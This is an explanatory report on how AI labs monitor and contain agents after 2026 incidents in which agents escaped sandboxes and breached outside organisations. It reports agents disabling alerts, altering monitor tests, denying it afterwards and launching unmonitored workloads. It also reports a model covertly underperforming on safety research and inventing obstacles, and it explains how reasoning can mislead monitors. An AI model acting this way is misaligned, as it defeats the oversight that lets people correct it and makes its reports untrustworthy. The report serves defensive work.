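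The best evidence for the labs' reply comes from 20 September, when the boundary failed but the monitoring worked. OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face took place over three days, from 11 to 13 July, so an alert within minutes would leave time to act in a case like that. The September breach is only one incident, though, and the account of it is OpenAI's own.

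OpenAI's large test in September also examined the sandbox and the monitors together, which is the right approach because a lab needs to know whether the same agent can defeat both. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company wrote that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort.

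Some dependence between the layers will remain however well engineers separate the software. A more capable model is probably better at both finding flaws in a sandbox and avoiding a monitor's attention, so one improvement in the model can weaken both layers. Alignment is an even less independent layer, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best when the model writes down its intentions honestly, and a badly misaligned model might not.

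Labs can look for shared causes of failure before an agent finds them. For each layer, engineers can list the software it runs on, the credentials that can change it, the people who administer it and the exceptions in its rules. Any item on two lists could make both layers fail together. Engineers can then switch off one layer in a test environment and see whether the remaining layers hold against their testing agents.

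## How does monitoring turn agent activity into a human decision?

OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package mirror in May, and an alert on 27 June led responders to the same activity, but nobody stopped the runs. A monitoring system therefore has to pick a few troubling cases out of an enormous amount of harmless work and also get them quickly to someone who can stop a run.

### OpenAI's pipeline, stage by stage

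OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring system the company expanded after the Hugging Face incident. Checks that use few resources screen large amounts of activity and pass suspicious cases to slower checks that use more.

The cheapest checks are activation probes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which represent what it is processing. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

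s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are activations and the w's are weights learned from examples of good and bad behaviour. The probe flags the activity when s exceeds a chosen threshold. It needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of models, so it has an interest in this result.

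OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms at this stage, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. This sample is more useful for finding gaps in the probes than for catching individual cases. It has only a 5% chance of including any single bad session that gets past the probes, but if they miss a type of misbehaviour that occurs in 100 sessions, it has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

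Next, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which should help it judge whether the agent knew an action was forbidden.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the monitored agent's earlier transcripts, and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. Long tasks need this extra step because an agent can process only a limited amount of text at once and has to summarise its earlier work. For example, a reviewer might see an agent using an administrator's password, and the investigator could find out where the agent got it. OpenAI runs security investigators, which look for incidents that need a response, and alignment investigators, which look for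 behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

For sensitive workloads, an automated security investigator then compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents to decide whether to alert a person. Unlike the transcript, network logs don't include the agent's own explanations of its actions.

Not every workload goes through every stage:

| Workload | Activation probes | Model review | Check against network records | Alerts to people on call |
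|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Skipped | At the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its work | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | Skipped | Same as above | Yes | Switched off |
| Evaluations | Yes | If a probe flags the activity, or it falls in the 5% sample | Yes | Business hours |
| Other monitored work | Yes | Same as for evaluations | Only if sensitive | Business hours |

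Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. NDTV Profit attributes the skipped screening stage to the probes' sensitivity. Perhaps they would flag so much reinforcement learning activity that screening it would save little. When a workload skips the check against network records, the security investigator can alert people directly.

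An agent may work for a long time before it ends its turn by handing control back to whoever set the task. OpenAI is therefore moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart for frontier training and internal Codex use.

OpenAI's earlier system was simpler. In March, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking at its maximum reasoning effort to review its coding agents. The October system adds probes to reduce the amount of reading and investigators to follow up on what the reviewer finds, and it also covers training and evaluations. This wider coverage is the change most relevant to the events of July, because OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the cyber evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began.

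### Why one good monitor isn't enough

Misbehaviour serious enough to need a response is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab's agents run 1,000,000 sessions and 10 are bad. A monitor with 90% recall flags 9 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the harmless sessions. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts are real, although it classifies 99.9% of all sessions correctly.

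The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are bad, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than r for the people who read the alerts. Raising recall to 100% would add one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500 false ones.

If a person needed ten minutes for each alert, reviewing all 1,009 would take about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days. A second stage that kept 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones would leave about 9 true and 10 false alerts, which one person could review in just over three hours. Nearly half of those alerts would be real, so the reviewer would have good reason to take each one seriously.

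A second stage may not perform this well in practice. The harmless sessions that reach it are the ones that look most like misbehaviour, such as a security engineer's legitimate test. If the second stage kept 20% of them, people would have to review 200 false alerts. A stage that checks new evidence, such as network records, has a better chance of distinguishing these sessions from real misbehaviour than one that rereads the same transcript.

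Each stage also misses some bad sessions, and later stages can't recover them. Four stages that each keep 95% of the bad sessions reaching them would together keep only about 81%. This is why OpenAI sets its early stage to flag too much.

A larger share of alerts are real in workloads where agents misbehave more often. In the UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Among 1,000 such runs, the same monitor would flag about 74 bad runs and one harmless one. The real false-alarm rate would probably be higher, because permitted hacking looks a lot like forbidden hacking. Even so, a lab can reasonably wake someone for an alert from a cyber evaluation but leave the same alert from ordinary coding until morning.

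### When someone is on call

When paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts can also pause the affected work automatically while people investigate. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging around the clock for everything. Only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Paging for other activity is limited to business hours, except for internal Codex use, where it is off and a finding presumably waits until someone looks at the reports.

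Agents work around the clock, but a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came at weekends, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Under the October schedule, an alert from a cyber evaluation on a Saturday would apparently wait until Monday, unless it was one that pauses the work automatically. An agent acting every ten seconds would take 22,680 actions between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday.

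OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes. A missing or sleeping responder would then delay the research instead of giving the agents more time. However, each false alarm that nobody answered would also stop someone's work.

OpenAI also monitors some use of its most capable models outside the company, but doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

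### The replay and the September escape

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left responders enough time to intervene.

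This is the company's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so the monitors may do better on it than on an unfamiliar one.

The two intervals suggest that OpenAI counted from a fairly late point, perhaps because it replayed only some of the runs. Agents had been back on the public internet since just after midnight on 8 July, three days before the break-in, and had first got out in May. An alert half an hour after either event would have given far more than 30 hours' warning.

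A replay also cannot show whether people would have acted on the alert or failed to, as they did in June. ExploitGym was also an evaluation, so under the October schedule people might have seen the alert promptly only if it arrived during business hours.

The DNS escape of 20 September is better evidence because it happened during a live training run. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment.

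Even eighteen minutes would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database. The September escape also happened on a Sunday during frontier training, the only work whose alerts can page a responder at any hour. The same alert from an evaluation might have waited until the next day.

### What a responder needs

The person who receives the alert needs the authority to stop a run without asking the team that owns it, because that team wants the result. Stopping a run by mistake usually does little harm, since the run can often resume from a saved copy, but stolen credentials remain usable until someone replaces them.

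People with the authority to stop a run also need a tool that works. One command should pause every agent in the run, including any helpers the agents have launched, revoke their credentials and block their network access. It should use credentials that the agents' cluster doesn't hold, because agents that had taken over the cluster could otherwise interfere with it. Staff also need to rehearse a shutdown before an emergency, so that they find gaps such as the saved model that OpenAI missed in July.

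The stop tool also has to preserve evidence. Labs often delete a sandbox, along with its files and running programs, when its job ends, so a responder who ends the job may leave investigators with only the external logs. Pausing the sandbox and copying its disk and memory lets investigators learn what the agent did.

To judge an alert, the responder needs to know what the agent was allowed to do. After its July incidents, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, including its permitted targets and actions. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. If the alert of 27 June had come with the test's scope, OpenAI's staff could have seen that the test called for hacking but not for taking over the company's package mirror.

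A written escalation rule tells the responder what to do at three in the morning without having to persuade anyone. A lab's rule might look like this invented example:

| What the alert shows | Immediate action | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tried a forbidden connection, and the network blocked it | Pause that run | The run's owner and the security team, the same day |
| An agent reached the internet or another agent's sandbox | Pause every run that shares the same services | The head of incident response, within 15 minutes |
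| An agent obtained administrator rights or other people's credentials | Pause those runs and revoke every credential they could reach | The same person and the company's leadership, within 30 minutes |
| An agent may have affected an outside organisation | All of the above | The outside organisation, as soon as the lab can identify it |

The rule should cover restarting as well as stopping, to prevent a premature restart like OpenAI's on 7 July. A paused run should stay paused until a named person has read all the findings about it, including those from other teams, and approved the restart in writing.

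Reviewers can also dismiss valid alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes rejected warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A lab could also have a second person check a random sample of dismissed alerts, much as OpenAI samples activity that its probes don't flag.

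Alerts need to run through a channel that agents can't disable, even by accident. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. If the alerts had run through an account outside the agent's permissions, the misunderstanding would not have affected them.

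### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind do it

Anthropic has mainly relied on reviewing transcripts after the fact. Diario TI's (2026) comparison of the three labs describes an automated system that uses weaker models to read records of how stronger ones are used internally. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking. People then follow up on what these systems flag.

Human review of agent activity can be slow. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Diario TI, they found that human review lagged by days, and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it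 redacted nothing. The report's data ended on 15 July, so the delays they describe predate the changes Anthropic made after its incidents.

Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. Reviewing transcripts can still uncover patterns and help a lab repair its systems, but it can't stop an action that has already reached someone else.

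Over the summer, Anthropic added a real-time classifier to its internal evaluations. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier detects this behavior, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI's system, by contrast, mostly lets the agent continue until a responder or an automatic pause intervenes.

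Blocking everywhere would be disruptive. The agents in the earlier storage estimate took 259 million actions a day. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of those actions and ended the task each time, it would stop about 259,000 tasks a day. It makes more sense to block where a mistake could do serious damage and review ordinary work afterwards. Anthropic's choices broadly fit this pattern. It put the real-time classifier into evaluations and a modified version into higher-risk training environments, and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

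Google DeepMind has published less about the monitoring it runs. It built a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent from a prototype that reviewed coding-agent tasks after the fact. Four Flynn, its vice-president of security, told Fortune that part of the June plan was already in production. Diario TI notes that the company hasn't specified which parts, and found no published outside review of its system. The plan's three measures (coverage, recall and time-to-response) are sensible, but without figures from the system in use, outsiders can't tell how quickly an alert reaches a person.

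### Reliance on readable reasoning

All three companies depend heavily on reading what their models write as they work through a task. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying evidence, and the written reasoning may show which it is doing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures this both during training and before deployment.

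An agent's reasoning may omit what a monitor needs to detect misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that during safety research, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

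The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. The comparison measured a problem that the monitors had missed in the transcripts.

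A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. According to Diario TI, METR examined an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and found that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the reasoning, and about 50% when it didn't. The model had presumably written a justification that the monitor accepted. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. But one incident doesn't show that monitors generally work better without reasoning, since other models have openly written about cheating in their reasoning. A lab could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alert, though this would produce more false alarms.

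Choosing a model for the monitor is also difficult. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and they want evidence that such monitors deserve trust. A monitor closely related to the agent may share its blind spots or accept its excuses. A weaker, older model is easier to trust but may fail to understand what the agent is doing. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using its sibling models Terra and Luna, though part of the advantage came from instructions OpenAI had tuned for Sol. The company published no detection rates, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

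### Why labs avoid training models against their monitors

During reinforcement learning, a lab could use a monitor to withhold reward whenever a model's reasoning reveals that it cheated. When OpenAI tried this in experiments, agents continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

For example, suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.3, while cheating always earns 1. If the lab cancels the reward whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating still earns 1. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, which is now silent cheating. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating earn 1, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

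Removing the flagged attempts from training has a similar effect, because the only cheats left for the model to learn from are the silent ones. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged attempts in training. It also runs the monitors asynchronously, so training doesn't stop while an investigation is under way.

The drawback is that the lab keeps rewarding behaviour it knows to be bad. Repairing the task so that cheating no longer works is a better remedy. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments this spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

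A monitor that blocks actions during training raises the same problem. If it ends a task whenever it detects an escape attempt, the agent loses the reward for that task and may learn to make attempts the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic modified its real-time classifier for training environments to avoid giving models this incentive.

Labs can also train on a model's reasoning by mistake. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had done so, and traced this to several misconfigurations in its training software. It has since added technical safeguards, but a model trained this way may already have learned to write less revealing reasoning. Labs therefore need to check automatically that monitoring stays separate from training, just as they need to check a sandbox's network settings.

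Even complete separation leaves some indirect pressure. OpenAI uses counts of flagged behaviour to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. These decisions were reasonable, but a lab that repeatedly discards runs with many flags and keeps those with few may end up selecting models whose misbehaviour its monitors can't detect. This pressure is much weaker than that from a reward applied to every attempt, because people rarely make such decisions. A lab could check for it by keeping one monitor out of all training decisions and seeing whether that monitor still finds misbehaviour after the others stop flagging any.

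## How can a lab tell that its monitoring is complete and switched on?

If a lab sees no alerts, it can't tell from that alone whether its agents are behaving or its monitor has stopped working. It needs separate evidence that the monitor receives the activity it is supposed to examine, and that an alert would reach a person.

### How coverage limits detection

Multiplying coverage by recall gives an upper limit on the share of bad activity that a lab catches. With 90% for each, the limit is 81%. A more general formula allows for bad activity that gathers where nobody looks:

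detection = r(1 − u)

Here r is recall and u is the share of bad activity that falls in the unexamined part. With an even spread, u is 10% and detection is 81%. If half of the bad activity falls in the unexamined part, detection drops to 45%, and if 90% does, it drops to 9%. Coverage is 90% in all three cases.

Bad activity can be concentrated in unmonitored work even if no agent planned it. Staff are more likely to overlook unusual work, such as one-off experiments and tests by outside firms, and agents in unusual set-ups are more likely to run into broken tools and impossible tasks.

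A coverage figure also depends on what the lab counts. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring, mostly in bespoke or local set-ups. That figure apparently covered only coding-agent traffic, so it left out the cyber evaluations where the July incident began, which had no misalignment monitors. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August and estimated that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered between May and July may have gone unreviewed. They also found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has mostly fixed, but they did not verify the fixes. The two estimates cover different periods and may count traffic differently, but the gap between them is a good reason for someone other than the lab to check such figures.

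### What a sample can reveal

Having a capable model read everything is expensive, so labs examine some activity only by sampling. If a lab examines a random share s of its transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one of n bad runs is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 0.2% sample and 100 similar bad runs, that is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. The chance reaches 95% only with about 1,500 bad runs.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July, gives the sampling rates for its after-the-fact monitoring of internal traffic. The first two columns below come from the ai.rud.is summary, and the chances are calculated with the formula.

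| Internal traffic | Share examined | Chance of examining at least one of 10 bad items | One of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | All | 100% | 100% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

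Both ai.rud.is and Diario TI place the cyber evaluation incidents in the 0.2% group. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved at least six runs. If the sample consisted of whole runs, it had about a 1% chance of including any of six.

If the lab samples individual model calls instead, an agent that makes 500 calls has a 63% chance of having at least one examined. But if only five of those calls show anything wrong, the chance of examining at least one of those five is again about 1%.

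A 0.2% sample, like OpenAI's random 5%, is more useful for finding faults that affect many runs than for finding rare ones. A 0.2% sample of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic later searched would contain about 282 runs. If 1 run in 100 had an open internet connection, the sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one such run, but the monitor would also have to check for open connections to detect the fault.

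In its Risk Report, Anthropic relies partly on its monitoring to argue that its models don't misbehave widely. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company didn't notice real break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The frequency of the behaviour helps to settle this dispute. Sampling can support a claim about behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, but it provides almost no evidence about behaviour that occurs in six runs out of 141,006, and those six runs harmed real companies. When Anthropic announced wider monitoring at the end of August, it gave no new sampling rates.

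### The contractor-traffic gap

Anthropic also had no classifiers running on one whole source of traffic. Outside vendors supply contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but these did not run on any traffic from the contractors' platforms until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access over those eleven months. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

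A single setting, meant only for internal use, caused this by turning off both the blocking and the recording of flags. The missing flags could be found only by going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent during that period. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

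These classifiers detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but the same fault could disable any monitor. Anthropic did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

An alert for an unusual lack of flags might have exposed the fault early. The later review flagged an average of about 25 transcripts a week. A live classifier would have flagged a different number, and tests of the safeguards probably came in bursts, so a week with few or no flags would be weak evidence of a fault. But a month without any flags should have prompted someone to check. A lab can record how many flags each monitor normally raises for each source of traffic and alert staff when the number falls far below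 that.

### Keeping the settings out of reach

Agents sometimes weaken monitoring themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases from ordinary engineering work. In one, an agent silenced security alerts after a user told it not to post on Slack. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. In the other, an agent that was moving code left the monitor out, changed the automatic test meant to guarantee monitoring, and later denied having removed the monitor. OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically.

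Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring and doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. Engineers can fix the settings without that explanation. The monitor's code, its list of alert recipients and its tests should be stored where agents can't write to them, and changes to them should follow the same two-person rule as access to model weights. Instructing agents to leave the monitor on is weaker protection. In the second case, the agent was given that instruction and passed a looser version to its helper.

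OpenAI also found several cases in which agents it was monitoring launched new workloads without monitoring. A lab can avoid this by attaching the monitor to the servers that run the model. The monitor then covers every new workload from its first call, and anyone who wants an exemption has to ask for one. Each exemption needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If the setting behind Anthropic's contractor gap had expired after 30 days, someone would have had to justify renewing it in June 2025.

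Monitoring at the server would also cover staff who use unusual tools. Anthropic had no monitoring record of the helper agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster. According to ai.rud.is, this was because the company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring the AI use of the employee who had launched the parent agent. Staff learned about the unmonitored agents from the damage. Anthropic is building controls into the systems that run its models, so that employees can't accidentally launch agents with weaker safeguards.

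In response, OpenAI gave auto-review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case for each category of workload and to terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. The second measure should be more dependable, because checking whether a workload has a working monitor doesn't require a model to judge what an agent is trying to do.

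### Stopping work when the monitor fails

Monitors also crash, fall behind and lose their connections. A fail-open system lets agents continue when this happens, and a fail-closed system stops them. One fail-closed design uses short permits:

1. While the monitor is working and up to date, it issues each workload a permit that lasts five minutes.
2. The model server checks for a valid permit before it answers a call.
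3. If the monitor fails or falls too far behind, it issues no new permits, and the agents pause when their current ones expire.
4. An engineer receives an alert, and the agents resume once the monitor has examined the backlog.

An agent acting every ten seconds could take 30 actions before its permit ran out. That is tolerable for ordinary coding, but for high-risk actions, such as changing a network rule, the server can require a new permit each time.

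Stopping agents whenever their monitor is down means losing work. If the monitor is available 99% of the time, the agents would lose about 88 hours a year. With two copies that fail independently, both would be down for only about 53 minutes a year. Low-risk work could also continue for an hour during an outage if the system stores everything for later review.

### Test events

A test event is a harmless action that should raise an alarm. For instance, a scripted program in an ordinary sandbox could try to open a marked file it isn't permitted to read, and an alert should reach the person on call within 15 minutes. The test has to confirm that the alert reaches that person. In OpenAI's Slack case, a test that checked only whether the monitor recorded a finding would have passed.

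The lab should run such an event every day for each kind of workload and each source of traffic. A daily test from a contractor's account, using a harmless message written to trigger the classifier, could have revealed Anthropic's gap within a day instead of eleven months.

A lab can use easy events to check that the alarm works, but it needs harder ones to measure recall. If a monitor catches 20 out of 20 realistic bad sessions, the lab can be 95% confident only that its recall on sessions like those is above 86%. Catching 100 out of 100 raises that lower bound to 97%.

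OpenAI evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. Invented material may become less useful over time. OpenAI warns that models are getting better at noticing inconsistencies in synthetic data, so a test environment that convinced one generation may look artificial to the next. The warning is about models under test, but a monitor is often a model too, and might treat an obvious test differently from real activity. Recorded sessions with a few details changed are harder to recognise as tests.

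Test events can also lead people to ignore alarms. Responders should pause the run before checking whether the alert was a test. Otherwise they may dismiss a real attack as a test, as OpenAI's staff may have done on 27 June.

### Counting calls

Test events check a few paths through the system. Reconciliation checks the total by comparing the number of model calls the lab's servers answered with the number for which the monitor returned a verdict. The first number has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the servers' own usage records. The figures below are invented and cover one day.

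| Workload | Calls answered | Calls examined | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 138,000,000 | 137,862,000 | 138,000 | 99.9% |
| Coding agents | 60,000,000 | 59,940,000 | 60,000 | 99.9% |
| Evaluations | 2,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 | 0% |
| Total | 200,000,000 | 197,802,000 | 2,198,000 | 98.9% |

The total looks healthy even though nobody is monitoring evaluations, so a lab needs separate figures for each workload. At Anthropic, separate figures for the contractors' platforms would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day and no monitoring verdicts.

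If a lab only compares the total number of calls with the total number of examinations, a call examined twice can hide another that nobody examined. Giving each call a unique ID lets the lab list exactly which ones weren't examined, subtract approved exemptions, and investigate the rest.

The same method works for samples. A 0.2% sample of a million calls should contain about 2,000, and chance alone will rarely change that number by more than 100. If the monitor examined only 1,200, something is wrong with the sampling. This check would suit the lowest group in Anthropic's table, where the sampling was inconsistent.

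Usage records won't include a model running on a server the lab doesn't know about, so the lab also has to compare its list of monitored servers with records of which machines loaded the model's weights and which chips were busy. This check might have found the saved version that OpenAI's staff missed when they shut down its research model in July.

### What auditors and outside reviewers need to see

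OpenAI stated in November that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but outsiders have no reconciliation figures to check this against. One remedy is internal audit, a function that examines a company's controls and reports directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to auditing access controls, logging and monitoring. They also expect audits of these systems to stay valid longer than tests of a model, because the systems change more slowly. But OpenAI's monitoring changed substantially between July and October, so an audit from early July would have been out of date by autumn.

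If a fault starts at a random time, the next audit is on average six months away when audits are annual and about six weeks away when they are quarterly. Automated checks therefore have to find most faults, and auditors have to test whether those checks work.

Policies and organisation charts would probably not have revealed the contractor gap. Gomez and colleagues also list technical information, such as logs, monitoring systems and code, among the sources auditors might use. To judge whether monitoring is complete, a reviewer needs:

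- the list of workloads, with every exemption and its expiry date
- the reconciliation for each workload, and the server records behind it
- the history of changes to the monitor's settings
- the results of all test events, including failures
- permission to run test events without warning the monitoring team

Together these would show an attacker or a misbehaving agent which activity is not monitored. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public Risk Report to keep them out of search engines and the data that future models learn from. Restricting such details to staff may not be enough, because agents running with an employee's permissions may be able to read them too unless the lab stores them separately. When Anthropic redacted a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, it made the hidden text available to its technical employees and its internal stress-testing team.

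Gomez and colleagues suggest giving reviewers different levels of access, limiting how long and how fast they can read, or having them work in a clean room, a controlled environment for handling sensitive material. But if the limits are so tight that reviewers receive only the records a company selects, they can't find what the company overlooked. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's cyber incidents allows broader access. Anthropic says that METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR. The initial term is eight weeks.

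Reviewers with confidential access can still criticise a company in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic could redact what METR published about their monitoring. Members of the US Congress asked Anthropic to commit to releasing METR's full findings on the cyber incidents, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar.

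Anthropic had a Claude model check its August report against internal records, and the model objected that the company had removed an entire incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticism fair. Reviewers could likewise publish an abstract account of gaps in monitoring, giving the coverage for each broad type of work and the length of the longest outage, and withhold the location of any gap until the lab has closed it.

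## How much can existing security teams build, and how fast?

Security teams already have firewalls, login systems, host sensors and log stores, and they can adapt most of these for AI agents in weeks or months. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that established security fundamentals remain essential. OpenAI similarly concluded from its own incident that groups of attacking agents don't change the rules of security, but that defenders need to apply them more strictly.

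Other parts of the work have few established practices. No standard product can reliably determine an agent's intent from its transcript.

### Established work and new work

The times below come from the organisations' own accounts of 2026.

| Component | Established security practice | What is new for AI agents | Observed time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network blocking | Firewalls that deny outbound traffic except to approved destinations | Agents look for indirect routes through approved services | OpenAI blocked its research environment in a day, but its long-term rules were unfinished after five weeks |
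| Identity and access | Central logins, short-lived credentials, removal of unused rights | Identities for thousands of short-lived agents, each linked to a task and a person | Anthropic reduced standing access in two to three months; no published time for per-agent identities |
| Host sensors | Software that reports new processes, changed files and gains in privileges | Harmless research jobs written by agents can look strange | Anthropic expanded its sensors in the same two to three months; OpenAI was still adding them after five weeks |
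| Log storage | Central collection and append-only storage | Reasoning and tool calls, linked across agents | No published time; Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 |
| Sandboxes | Containers and virtual machines | Models that can find unknown flaws | OpenAI required microVMs within a day, but its agents still found ways out of virtual machines two months later |
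| Transcript monitoring | Fraud detection and insider-threat analysis, which are only loosely similar | Judging intent from reasoning and actions | Anthropic built a first real-time classifier for evaluations in under six weeks |
| Stop mechanism | Remote isolation of a machine or account | Finding every running copy of a model | OpenAI took nine days to find the last known copy, and its company-wide stop tool was unfinished after five weeks |

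Even established controls can take months to install. Blocking all outbound traffic takes one rule, but then every job that downloads a package or a dataset stops working. To write a rule that can stay in place, engineers usually record which destinations each job contacts, ask the job's owner which ones it needs, and block the rest. This is slow when a job is old and its owner has left.

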